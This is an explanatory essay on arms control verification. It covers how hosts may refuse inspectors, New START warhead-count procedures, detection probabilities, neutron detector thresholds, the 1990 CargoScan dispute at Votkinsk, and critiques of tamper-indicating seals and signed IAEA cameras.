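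The agency also cannot retaliate. If Moscow had struck off a third of the American missile inspectors, Washington could have found reasons to do the same to the Russians, within the treaty's limits. Grossi has no Iranian inspectors to expel in return. A neutral agency therefore lacks the deterrent that rival states have when they inspect each other, and can only turn to its Board. The Board consists of governments, some of which the host regards as enemies. Iran's complaint in 2023 was mostly about the Board's politics, but it acted against the inspectors.

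### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil took the opposite approach, using only Brazilian inspectors in Argentina and only Argentine inspectors in Brazil. Both countries had developed uranium enrichment in the 1970s and 1980s, partly in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro to verify compliance.

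A commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians runs ABACC. It oversees a small permanent secretariat, headed alternately by an Argentine and a Brazilian. Most of the inspectors are specialists who keep their jobs in their own country's nuclear institutions and work for ABACC when called on. Each government proposes candidates, and the commission draws up the list of inspectors. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and very roughly a hundred inspections take place each year.

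Under this arrangement, a host can hardly object that an inspector comes from a rival country, because her nationality is the reason she was sent. The arrangement also restores reciprocity, since if Brazil started rejecting the best Argentine enrichment experts, it would have to expect Argentina to reject Brazil's best experts too.

Under mutual inspection, two neighbours might also agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA's involvement guards against this. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect in 1994. ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their inspections, often visit plants together and share some equipment to avoid duplicating work. But the IAEA makes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions, so outsiders don't have to rely on the two governments vouching for each other.

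ABACC has lasted for more than thirty years, longer than any of the missile treaties. But Argentina and Brazil were not enemies when it began. Both had civilian presidents by the mid-1980s, and those presidents had toured each other's enrichment sites before ABACC existed. It seems to have preserved a trust that was already growing. Nobody knows how it would fare in a crisis like Iran's, with sanctions and then bombing.

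### Three rules for refusing an inspector

The missile treaties and the IAEA between them supply three rules.

| | For listed causes only | At will | At will, with review of repeated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applied | New inspectors under START I and New START | New gate staff under INF and START I | IAEA inspectors |
| What the host must show | A past indictment, conviction, expulsion or, under New START, removal | Nothing | Nothing |
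| What restrains the host | The list of causes, and fear of retaliation | Fear of retaliation | The Board of Governors |
| Main danger | A spy with a clean record gets in | The host removes the best specialists | The same, while the review drags on |

A rule that lets the host refuse inspectors only for listed causes gives the inspecting party's experts the most protection and the host's secrets the least. In 1988 the United States kept seven suspected spies out of Magna. Under START I's rule for short-visit inspectors, it would have had to admit any of them it had never charged, convicted or expelled. That is tolerable if the visit is brief and escorts stay with the inspectors, but much less so if the inspectors live beside the plant for two years.

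A right to refuse inspectors without giving a reason suits cases where the host's main fear is the individual inspector and the inspecting party can easily send someone else. It depends heavily on reciprocity to prevent abuse. When two states have similar numbers of inspectors in each other's territory, a government that abuses the right will soon have its own inspectors refused. A host that sends no inspectors of its own faces no comparable deterrent.

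The IAEA's rule is meant to supply that missing restraint, but Iran's case suggests that the restraint is weak. It may have done some good, since Iran went on accepting new inspectors and never used Article 9 to shut the agency out completely. But the Board took most of a year to ask Iran to accept the experts again, and had no way to make it do so. The clause is aimed at a state that refuses all inspectors, and does not deal well with one that carefully selects a few to refuse.

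Under the IAEA's rules, an inspector whom the host refuses leaves before the search for a replacement begins. This is partly why a host can use refusals to deprive a team of a skill. If the inspector's designation stayed in force until the host had accepted someone with similar experience, the host could still refuse any individual, but the team would keep the skill. The host would have to tolerate an unwelcome inspector for some weeks, and it would still need a way to remove a suspected spy at once.

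## How an inspection proceeds and what the host may hide

A host that has accepted the inspectors' names can still limit what they see when they arrive. New START's Type One inspection, for example, was a narrow check on a very secret object. At a missile base, the team picked one missile and checked that it carried as many warheads as the host had declared. The host had to let the inspectors count the warheads but could keep them all covered.

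### From the first notice to the choice of a missile

At least 32 hours before a team landed, the host was told it was coming. The notice did not name a base, but it narrowed the possibilities because each country had only two points of entry, each with its own list of sites. After landing, the team leader had four hours to give the escort the site and type of inspection in writing.

The escort then had to say how many of the base's deployed missiles were there. According to the American commentary that the International Panel on Fissile Materials reproduces, if fewer than half were present, the team leader could inspect the base anyway, choose another site served by the same point of entry, or go home without using up an inspection. The threshold was 30% for missiles on submarines, many of which are at sea at any time, and 70% for bombers. Without this rule, a host could have emptied a base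 and let the inspectors waste one of their ten annual visits on it.

Within an hour of the time set for naming the site, the host had to restrict activity at the base. It could not remove missiles, or any container, closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hold one. It also could not open closed silo doors or start work on adding or removing warheads. The host could break these rules for emergency repairs, but the team could then cancel the inspection.

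The host had 24 hours after the inspectors named the site to bring them there, so the freeze could run for most of a day before any inspector could check whether the host was observing it. Because a warhead is much smaller than a missile, a host willing to break the rules could have driven one out in an ordinary van. But it would first have had to open a silo, which a satellite might see, and it did not yet know which missile the inspectors would choose.

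At the base, the two sides had an hour for a safety briefing and paperwork. The host gave the inspection team a written declaration of the total number of warheads on the base's deployed missiles, the number on each missile, and the numbers of missiles and launchers of each type. The team leader chose one missile for the warhead count only after receiving this declaration. The leader could also choose one silo that the host had declared empty, and if it contained a missile, the team could count its warheads too.

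The order of these steps probably mattered more than any of the deadlines. The host had to declare a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open. If it had declared the counts afterwards, it could have told the truth about that missile and lied about the others. It also could not easily admit to extra warheads on the day of the inspection, because the counts for the individual missiles would then have added up to more than the total it had previously reported for the base.

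START I had no declared warhead count for each missile. It assigned every missile of a given type the same number of warheads, and inspectors checked only that the chosen missile did not exceed that number. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) notes that in July 2009 the United States had more than 5,900 deployed warheads by START I's count, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

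### Counting warheads under covers

Once the team leader had chosen a silo, the freeze ended for the rest of the base. The inspectors used a satellite receiver to check that they were at the right silo. The escort decided where they stood, normally no more than 50 metres away, and had to give them a clear view of the silo's upper edge and of anything that came or went. The host decided when to open the door, but the inspectors could watch it open.

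The warheads sit on the missile's *front section*, under a protective nose called the shroud. The host could prepare the front section for viewing in the silo or take it off and drive it to a building. If the host took the front section away, some inspectors could each look down at the top of the missile for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole section had come off. The others could follow the vehicle and keep it in sight.

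The host then removed the shroud and covered the warheads, and it could do this out of the inspectors' sight. The danger for the count was that the host might use this privacy to swap the front section for one with fewer warheads, or to take off an extra warhead and hide it in a corner. The detailed rules reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative dealt with both tricks:

- Before the host removed the shroud, the inspectors searched the room for a second front section or loose warheads.
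- While the host worked, they watched the exits or put seals on them, and nothing large enough to hold a warhead could leave unless they had checked it or said they did not need to.
- After the count, they searched the room again, including the space under the shroud.

The host could therefore work in private without affecting the count, since anything it removed from the missile would still be in the room when the inspectors came in.

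The inspectors counted *re-entry vehicles*, the cone-shaped shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Under New START, each one on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, even if it held a conventional explosive, so the inspectors did not need to know what was inside. The host could cover each re-entry vehicle and the platform that held them, as long as the inspectors could still count the vehicles.

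A cover wide enough to hide two re-entry vehicles would have made the count unreliable, so the inspectors could examine the covers before the host put them on. They could measure rigid covers. For covers with a hard frame and a soft outer layer, they could measure the height and base width, and for soft covers they could only look at the general shape. The US Navy had used a single rigid cover for the whole front section under START I, and New START allowed it to keep doing so, provided that each re-entry vehicle had its own cone in the cover.

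Each inspector could look at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. The time limit protected the host, because 15 minutes is plenty of time to count a handful of cones but gives an inspector little opportunity to study how they are arranged and mounted. Inspectors needed the distance limit because the escort chose where they stood and might otherwise have put them at the far end of a hangar.

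A front section can also carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys to confuse missile defences or dead weight for balance. The treaty did not count these if the missile also carried at least one nuclear warhead, so a dishonest host could have called an extra warhead a decoy. The team leader could challenge every such object. The host then had to satisfy the inspectors that it was not nuclear, and could choose to use a radiation detector to do so.

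Similar rules protected the rest of the base. Inspectors could look inside a building or container only if it was large enough to hold a missile, a missile's first stage or a mobile launcher. If an object was under a tarpaulin, START I's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* called for the escort to lift part of the cover and remove it completely only if necessary. Once the inspectors could see that the object was not a missile or a container for one, they had no right to examine it further, so the host had to reveal only enough to establish that.

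### Photographs, conversation and the report

New START's inspectors could not take photographs themselves. If the escort could not resolve a question about an object or building, the inspectors could ask the host to photograph it, and the host had to do so. Each side kept a copy with its report. This prevented inspectors from photographing something secret in the background, but still gave both governments evidence they could argue about later.

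Inspectors could speak to the host's personnel only through the escort. According to the American commentary, this was to stop them making requests directly to the staff of the base. The rule must also have made it harder to recruit an agent or pick up gossip. At least some of the escorts had to come from the base, because people who worked there knew its safety and security rules. When a team split into groups, the host supplied the telephones or radios they used to talk to each other. It also supplied the line to their embassy, so a sensible team leader would have assumed that the host was listening.

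The warhead count had no time limit. The inspectors then had up to 24 hours to check the rest of the site, unless some of them had already done so during the count. The team leader and the escort could agree to extend this period by up to eight hours. The inspectors read the serial numbers on missiles not in launchers and compared them with the shared database. They could also measure those missiles to confirm they were the declared type.

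At the end, both sides signed an inspection report. It contained the measurements, certified by personnel from both countries, and any unresolved questions, with photographs attached. The report did not judge whether the host had complied. If inspectors had found an unexplained eleventh cone on a missile declared to carry ten, they would have recorded it as a fact, and the governments would have taken it up in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which settled questions arising under the treaty.

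The public might not have heard what inspectors learned, because inspectors could not disclose it without the consent of both governments, even after they stopped being inspectors. This secrecy probably made hosts more willing to open their bases, and it let them correct honest mistakes without a public quarrel. But it also meant that legislators and independent experts had to rely largely on their own government's account of the findings.

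### The odds of finding an extra warhead

Ten inspections a year can be enough to catch large-scale cheating, even among hundreds of missiles. Suppose that one missile in five carries more warheads than the host declared, and that the inspectors choose one missile at random at each of ten inspections. Each choice has an 80% chance of missing the overloaded missiles, so the chance that all ten miss them is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The inspectors therefore have about an 89% chance of finding at least one.

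More generally, if a share *p* of the missiles is overloaded and the inspectors make *n* random choices, the chance that they detect at least one overloaded missile is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of missiles overloaded | 10 choices (one year) | 20 choices (two years) | 50 choices (five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 64% | 92% |
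| 1 in 100 | 10% | 18% | 39% |

How well these odds deter a host depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If it would gain *G* by getting away with cheating and lose *L* by being caught, it would lose on average by cheating when *L*/*G* is greater than the chance of escape divided by the chance of detection. For one missile in five over one year, that ratio is 0.11/0.89, or about 0.12, so the host should be deterred even if the loss were only an eighth of the gain. For one missile in twenty, the ratio is about 1.5, so the loss would have to be more than about one and a half times the gain.

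Small-scale cheating is thus fairly safe for a year or two, but it achieves little. If a state with 400 missiles put one extra warhead on every twentieth missile, it would gain 20 warheads, or 1.3% of New START's limit of 1,550. An official who wanted "adequate" verification, in the 1970s sense, could accept a modest chance of missing a violation of that size.

The calculation assumes that all ten inspections include a count of warheads on a missile. Some Type One inspections went to air bases, where the bombers normally carried no nuclear weapons and the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. If three of the ten went to air bases, the 89% would fall to 1 − 0.8^7, or 79%.

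It also assumes that inspectors recognise an extra warhead when they see one, but occasional misses would make little difference. If inspectors missed one in ten of the overloaded missiles they examined, the chance of at least one detection would still be 1 − 0.82^10, or 86%.

The weakest assumption is that every missile is equally likely to be selected. Inspectors could choose only from the missiles at the base, and a host had more than a day's notice that a team was coming. It could not have moved missiles in silos, but it could have sent overloaded truck-mounted missiles out on exercise. The team leader gained the right to go to another base only if more than half of the missiles were away. A host that had overloaded one in five could therefore have hidden them all, reducing the chance of detection from 89% to zero. It would have had to do this at every base the team might visit, before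 every inspection, and satellites might have noticed the pattern.

New START also allowed no more than two bases to receive a second Type One inspection in the same year. Once two bases had received one, the host knew that any other base already inspected that year would not have another Type One inspection until the next. The host could have added warheads there, but it would have had to remove them before the new year, opening the silos both times.

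Other departures from randomness helped the inspectors. They could use intelligence, so if a satellite had seen unusual activity at one silo, they could go straight to it. Concentrating the cheating at a few bases would not have helped the host unless it could guess which bases the inspectors would avoid. With ten bases of equal size and one visit to each, the inspectors are certain to find an overloaded missile if such missiles completely fill two bases, but have an 89% chance if the same number are spread evenly across all ten.

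### Why declared items say little about undeclared ones

These odds apply only to missiles on the host's list. Suppose a host accurately declares 400 missiles and hides another 40 in a warehouse it has never mentioned. Inspectors who choose missiles from the list could carry out a thousand inspections and correctly find that everything matches, without learning anything about the warehouse.

New START gave inspectors some chance of finding undeclared missiles, but only inside declared sites. They could search a base's maintenance area for missiles that the host had left off the list. Every missile also had a serial number that the host could not change, so a missile with an unlisted number would have been evidence of a violation. But inspectors could not go beyond the boundaries on the host's site diagram. The diagram had to include every building meant for declared weapons, and this rule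 did not cover buildings meant for undeclared ones. Where a facility had several separate inspection sites, inspectors could not inspect a truck on the road between them until it reached one.

START I went further than New START. The Congressional Research Service describes START I's monitoring as designed to detect and deter violations as well as to confirm the declared numbers. START I also named three suspect sites on each side that inspectors could visit, a list that New START dropped. Under New START, American monitors were no longer stationed at the Votkinsk missile factory, but Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left it so that American satellites could watch for the missile.

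Americans disagreed in 2010 about how much this mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), written by critics of the treaty, called its verification less rigorous than START I's and argued that verification should have become more reliable as the number of warheads fell. Arithmetic gives this view some support, since 100 hidden warheads would be 1.7% of START I's limit of 6,000 but 6.5% of New START's 1,550. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued on the other side that inspectors had fewer places to cover, about 35 Russian facilities compared with around 70 under START I. It expected serial numbers, notifications, satellites and inspections together to reveal any militarily significant breach. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service.

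New START checked declared missiles more exactly than START I had, so the treaty's supporters had the better case there. The critics were right that inspections had become weaker against secret missiles. The supporters were confident mainly because of satellites and the difficulty of running a secret missile force, which would need factories, crews, storage and repairs. An inspector might also read a hidden missile's number each time it passed through a declared site.

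Warheads are easier to hide than missiles, and New START did not limit the number in storage. Inspectors could therefore count three warheads on a missile without learning how many more the host kept in a bunker nearby, or how quickly it could load them. The American commentary says that Washington wanted a later treaty to cover stored warheads.

### What the IAEA may see

The IAEA has the same difficulty with undeclared material. It also struggles to count what states declare, because uranium and plutonium often come as powder, liquid or gas, so it keeps accounts. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 350 kg, which should leave 450 kg. If measurements show 447 kg, the missing 3 kg could be a theft or a measurement error.

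Measurement errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that handles 800 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could lose that much without anyone being sure. This is why the agency also relies on seals and cameras, which can show whether somebody has moved material.

In routine inspections under the model safeguards agreement, inspectors have access to the plant's records and to points agreed in advance with the state, where they can measure material or watch it pass. The state can keep them out of the rest of the plant, which protects commercial and technical secrets, such as the design of a centrifuge, much as covers conceal a warhead. But this arrangement does not help inspectors find a secret programme like Iraq's.

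Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal work that the state never declared. But the agency needs some reason to look in a particular place, so it will not visit a site that nobody suspects.

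A state can ask for *managed access*, in which inspectors may enter but the host restricts what they see. The host might cover equipment, turn off computer screens or choose the route through a building. The protocol allows this for safety and security, and to protect commercial secrets and information that could help others make nuclear weapons. The restrictions must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

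"Credible assurance" is a much harder standard to apply than New START's rule on covers. Under New START, both sides can see whether an inspector is able to count the cones under the covers. Whether a locked cabinet prevents "credible assurance" is a matter of judgement, so a host with something to hide has more room to argue.

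## Measuring instruments that both sides examine

If an American inspector at a Russian missile base suspected that a supposed decoy was a warhead, the host could respond by checking the object with a neutron detector. Plutonium constantly gives off neutrons, so a detector held close to a warhead counts more of them than the natural background produces. But both sides had to trust the detector, and neither had much reason to trust one that the other had built.

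Under New START, the inspecting party supplied the detector unless the two governments had agreed in the Bilateral Consultative Commission that the host could use its own. The side that had not supplied the detector could take it apart.

### From specimen to sealed container

Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, when the Americans supplied the equipment, they first gave Russia one specimen of each model to buy or examine. Russia had 30 days to say whether it would permit the equipment, and the Americans could not bring any to a point of entry until it gave permission. They then brought between one and three sets to each point of entry. Russian technicians had eight hours to examine the sets with Americans present, and could partly dismantle them as long as they damaged nothing. The sets then stayed in Russia in tamper-proof containers, and neither side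 could access them alone.

An arriving inspection team looked over the containers, chose one detector set and tested it with a small radioactive source that emitted about 3,000 neutrons a second. The team could not use the detector if its sensitivity differed by more than 15% from the value its laboratory had marked on it. This test would have caught a host that had secretly halved the detector's sensitivity. The team repeated the test at the missile base before anyone took measurements.

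When the host supplied the detector, the inspecting party did the dismantling. Some of the other rules changed as well.

| | Inspecting party supplies the detector | Host supplies the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines it | Host | Inspecting party |
| What the supplier hands over first | A specimen of each model | A specimen of each model, and documents on its physics and design |
| Who picks the set for an inspection | Inspection team | Inspection team |
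| Test with a neutron source | Every time | At the first check, then normally once in two years at most |
| Who sets the counting time | Inspecting party | Both governments, in the commission |

The host examined a detector to certify it, and the inspecting party examined it to authenticate it. This is probably why only the host had to hand over design documents. A Russian examiner might also have noticed a way to fool the American detector, and he did not have to mention it.

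Taking a detector apart may not reveal a well-hidden switch, and neither may testing it, because the switch can stay inactive during the test. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool against such tampering. The host builds several identical detectors, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and another to take home, where they can take it apart in private.

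Suppose the host builds ten units and rigs five, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and another to take home. The chance that they use a rigged unit and take home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%, and no other number of rigged units gives the host better odds. Half the time they will take home a rigged unit, which exposes the cheating only if they recognise the rigging when they examine it.

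New START's version was weaker. The supplier chose the specimen, so a clean specimen proved little about the sets that followed, and examiners could not damage those later sets. Kouzes and Fuller do recommend one of the treaty's precautions, which is never to leave inspectors alone with a unit just before it measures something secret, since they could plant a recorder.

They also recommend simple equipment, even an older processor instead of a faster one, because the examiners have to account for every feature. The American kit under New START was fairly simple, with two neutron detectors, two electronic counters, three programmable calculators, some measuring tapes and ten plastic bags to keep off the rain.

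### How many neutrons are too many

At the base, the escort operated the detector while the inspectors watched. The escort first took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile's front section. The two sides then calculated a comparison number by rounding *B* + 4√*B* up to a whole number, where *B* is the average of the two readings.

Next, the escort took two readings of the suspect object. The inspectors chose the point to measure and the distance, between seven centimetres and two metres. If the average of the two readings was no higher than the comparison number, the object was officially "non-nuclear". For example, the object passed at 140 counts or below if the background was 100 (100 + 4 × 10), and at 480 or below if the background was 400 (400 + 4 × 20).

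The margin of 4√*B* in the formula is about four standard deviations of the difference between the object's average count and the background average. Neutrons arrive at random, so if a detector counts *B* of them on average, its readings have a variance of *B*. Averaging two readings halves the variance to *B*/2. If the object emits no neutrons, its average and the background average both have this variance. When one independent quantity is subtracted from another, their variances add, so the difference between the averages has a variance of *B* and a standard deviation of √*B*.

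A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations about once in 32,000 tries. The real rate of false alarms was a few times higher, because a background reading that happened to be low also shrank the margin. With a true background of 100, the rate was roughly one in 10,000. A host that tested ten harmless objects a year would expect about one false alarm every thousand years.

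The rule was much less strict about missing a weak source. An object whose true average equals the comparison number will read below it, and so pass, about half the time. The following chances are for a background of 100.

| Counts the object adds to each reading | True average | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 96% |
| 40 | 140 | About 50% |
| 60 | 160 | 6% |
| 80 | 180 | 0.1% |

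An ordinary plutonium warhead would be easy to detect, because a few kilograms of weapons plutonium emit hundreds of thousands of neutrons a second, far more than the inspectors' test source. The borderline cases would be a warhead with heavy shielding around the plutonium, or one that relied on enriched uranium, which emits very few neutrons.

Longer readings would catch weaker sources. Suppose an object adds 40 counts to a background of 100 in 30 seconds, which equals the allowed margin, so it passes half the time. In 120 seconds it adds 160 counts to a background of 400, but the margin only doubles to 80, so the object passes less than once in a thousand tries. The choice of counting time, anywhere from 5 to 150 seconds, therefore mattered a good deal, and the inspecting party made that choice only if it supplied the detector.

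The rules also required a background below 450 counts unless the two sides agreed otherwise. If the background was higher, the escort had to find another place to measure it. This limit restricted how far a host could widen the margin by choosing a spot with high natural radiation, but it also restricted how long the readings could last.

The electronic counter could do the whole calculation and display the result. The host could then ask for somebody to repeat the calculation by hand, and the formula is simple enough for both sides to check the result this way. The negotiators presumably gave the host this right because a faulty counter might otherwise have caused a diplomatic incident over a decoy.

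If the object's average was too high, the inspectors recorded that fact in their report but did not declare the object nuclear.

Inspectors could not insist on any of this, because the host decided whether to use a detector. If no detector worked on the day, the team recorded that and carried on without one. The detector was most useful to a host that was telling the truth and wanted to settle a dispute quickly.

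Inspectors using neutron detectors under the INF Treaty had more power. The Americans worried that at bases converted from the banned SS-20 missile to the permitted SS-25, a canister might hold an SS-20. The two missiles had different neutron patterns because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team visited one base of each kind in the summer of 1989 and took benchmark readings, which their Soviet escorts confirmed on the spot. At later inspections, a reading within 50% of the benchmark cleared the missile. If the reading was further off, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one canister opened at random whatever the readings were, so rigging a detector could not have ruled out the discovery of a hidden SS-20.

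### Receivers that the host supplies

New START's inspectors used the host's satellite receivers at a silo, and only to confirm its coordinates. A receiver brought by an American team could have stored the exact position of everything the team drove past.

The two sides had agreed on the coordinates of four reference points near each point of entry, at least two kilometres apart. The host provided two satellite receivers, and the team tested both at two of these points, one chosen by the escort and the other by an inspector. A receiver passed if its reading was within 12 seconds of the agreed latitude and longitude (12 seconds of latitude is about 370 metres). If it failed, or could not connect to at least three satellites within half an hour, the host had to replace it.

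The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the escort carried. At the silo, the inspectors examined the seal, and the escort took the reading with an inspector participating.

This procedure would have exposed a receiver that was always wrong by the same amount, but not one programmed to work properly near the airport and give false readings near a missile field. The host also chose whether to use the American or the Russian satellite navigation system, so it could choose its own. Each side promised not to tamper with the signals. If no reading matched the silo's declared position, the team recorded this and the inspection continued.

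These weaknesses were probably tolerable because so little depended on the receivers. Silos don't move, and both governments had been photographing each other's silos from space for decades. If a host had taken inspectors to the wrong silo, they could have used a map to detect the substitution.

### Two trials of the late Cold War

Before New START, the two governments had learned some of this by trying out instruments on each other's territory. In the most ambitious trial, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, they measured each other's nuclear explosions.

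A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that distant seismographs could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. They wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and technicians calculate the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortens. Soviet officials preferred seismographs, which did not require foreigners beside the bomb. A cable that close could also pick up electrical signals from the bomb, so a host had good reason to examine anything the visitors connected to the cable.

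The United States set off its explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and the Soviet Union set off its own at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. Teams from both countries measured both explosions. When two sides measure the same explosion, neither has to trust the other's instrument completely. If one team gets 80 kilotons and the other gets 120, both know that at least one measurement is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the instruments worked while both sides were watching. In 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

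The other trial, at the Votkinsk missile factory, went less smoothly. The two sides used very different equipment. In 1989 the Americans at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured passing vehicles and sent the results to a computer (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The Soviets at Magna had four cameras and measured vehicles with a long striped pole. A pole is easy for the host to inspect, because it has no room for a hidden recorder and can be checked with a ruler.

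The Americans also wanted a large X-ray machine called CargoScan. The SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07, according to Harahan. CargoScan was supposed to detect that 20-centimetre difference through the walls of a railcar and a missile canister.

In December 1989 the two governments signed detailed rules for the machine. The Americans installed it in January and declared it ready, but the Soviets disagreed, objecting to the storage of images on magnetic tape and raising questions about joint operation and X-ray safety. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that they mainly wanted to prevent the machine from photographing more of the missile than was needed to establish the missile's dimensions. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The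 Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried that powerful X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel.

On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked for a scan. The Soviets refused, but agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where both sides watched it for eight days. Lifflander remembers the Soviet guards laying their weapons on the floor while the two sides threw a football. The factory faced $27,000 in fines for late delivery, and the Soviets asked, only half joking, whether the Americans would help pay.

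On 9 March the Soviets announced that the missile was leaving without a scan. Peterson protested and asked them to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, as expected in an SS-25 (the SS-20 had two). Two more missiles left that day after the Americans measured the railcars by hand. The American secretary of state, James Baker, sent a formal protest to Shevardnadze, and experts from both capitals then spent five days at the factory. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the machine within the December rules. CargoScan was scanning missiles by the end of the month.

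The quarrel did less harm than it might have because the treaty already let inspectors look inside eight canisters a year, so they could examine the disputed missile without the machine. Otherwise, they would have had only the outside measurements, which could not reliably distinguish the two missiles.

The two governments had agreed on a written description of CargoScan but then disagreed about whether the machine itself matched it. New START's rule on specimens sensibly addressed this kind of problem, whether or not its negotiators had Votkinsk in mind. If the host examines the actual equipment months ahead, the two sides can argue about any mismatch before a missile is waiting at the gate.

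The INF Treaty gave the host the final say over equipment that inspectors carried with them. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, an escort could object that an item might do something unconnected with the inspection, and the team leader could explain why the team needed it. If the escort was still not convinced, the item stayed behind, and the escort and team leader recorded their views for their governments.

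### Cameras and seals that work alone

The IAEA leaves cameras and seals in nuclear plants for months at a time, often with no inspector in the country, so it has to trust both the cameras and the pictures they take. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, distinguishes confidence that equipment reports accurately from confidence that the data came from that equipment in the right period and that nobody has altered them since. Americans who work on arms control tend to use "authentication" for the equipment, while the IAEA has usually used it for the data. Kouzes and Fuller warn that this difference causes some confusion.

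The agency's newer cameras protect the data by signing each picture. The camera computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the camera. An inspector with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the picture. If the signed data include the time and a serial number, she can also check whether any pictures are missing.

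The public key lets an inspector check signatures but not create them. This is useful when the IAEA shares a camera with a regional inspectorate, such as ABACC in South America or Euratom in the European Union, because both bodies can check the pictures but neither can forge them. If they shared a single secret key for both signing and checking, either body could fake a picture and blame the other.

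But a signature doesn't show that the scene was real. Someone could hold a photograph of an undisturbed storeroom in front of the lens, and the camera would sign the image. Anyone who opened the camera and copied the key could sign any image. The camera therefore needs a housing that reveals tampering, so the reliability of the signature depends partly on a seal. Neither the signature nor the seal stops a host from taking the camera down, as Iran did in 2022.

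The agency's traditional seal is a small metal capsule that closes a loop of wire. The agency photographs the random scratches inside the cap before an inspector uses the seal. When the inspector returns, she cuts the wire and sends the capsule to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. Someone who wanted to open a sealed container secretly would have to repair the wire invisibly or reproduce the scratches in a new cap. But the agency learns of a problem only after the inspector has gone home. With fibre-optic seals, which use a loop of glass fibre instead of wire, she can check on the spot.

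Plant operators also have their own scales and radiation detectors, and the IAEA can save money by using them. But the operator could adjust an instrument or change its readings before they reach the inspector's computer. Inspectors can check for adjustments by testing the instrument on a sample whose contents they have measured separately. They can guard against changed readings by taking the signal straight from the detector, before it passes through the operator's software.

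Inspectors need to recheck equipment that has been out of their sight, even if it was in perfect order when they left. Kouzes and Fuller proposed a procedure for a Russian store that would hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons, but much of it would suit any plant. Inspectors examine the seals on the equipment and on any radioactive sources they use to test it. They compare photographs of the circuit boards with earlier ones, and the installed software with a reference copy. They also test the instrument with a source picked at random and take some components home for examination. They repeat the procedure after any repair.

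Comparing installed software with a reference copy is of little use unless somebody has examined the reference copy. Kouzes and Fuller want inspectors to read the source code, the program as its programmers wrote it. Inspectors would then rebuild the working program from that code, using the same tools as the programmers, and confirm that the result is identical to the installed one. For ordinary commercial software, they suggest buying another copy anonymously, since a host could hardly have tampered with every copy on sale.

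### Do seals only look secure?

Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, argue that many of these protections are mostly for show. They worked at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where they looked for ways to defeat security devices. After studying many hundreds of seals, they concluded that most programmes that use them are "largely Security Theater". In their experience, the seals have serious design flaws and are easy to fake, and the people who inspect them rarely have the training to notice. They consider adhesive labels about as good as no protection. The INF agreement of 1989 gave tamper-indicating tape as an example of a suitable seal for equipment containers.

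Their criticism rests partly on a list of 25 warning signs, such as great urgency, strong political backing and a lack of attempts to break the device. They find that 16 of these signs often apply to nuclear seals and 17 to information barriers, which measure a secret object and release only an agreed answer. Six apply to the rule that two people must be present when anyone handles nuclear material.

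These scores are not very convincing. Johnston and Warner both wrote the list and did the scoring, and they concede that others might score differently. Several of the signs, including urgency, political investment and the difficulty of the task, would apply to almost any arms control measure, good or bad. Their experience with seals is much better evidence, although the paper does not describe how they defeated any particular one.

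One reply is that inspectors do not rely on seals alone. Kouzes and Fuller point out that if a camera watches a sealed box, an intruder has to defeat both the camera and the seal at once. Johnston and Warner answer that extra layers don't always help, especially if they leave the original weakness in place. Both can be right, because a camera helps if it works independently of the seal but adds little if its only protection is another seal of the same type.

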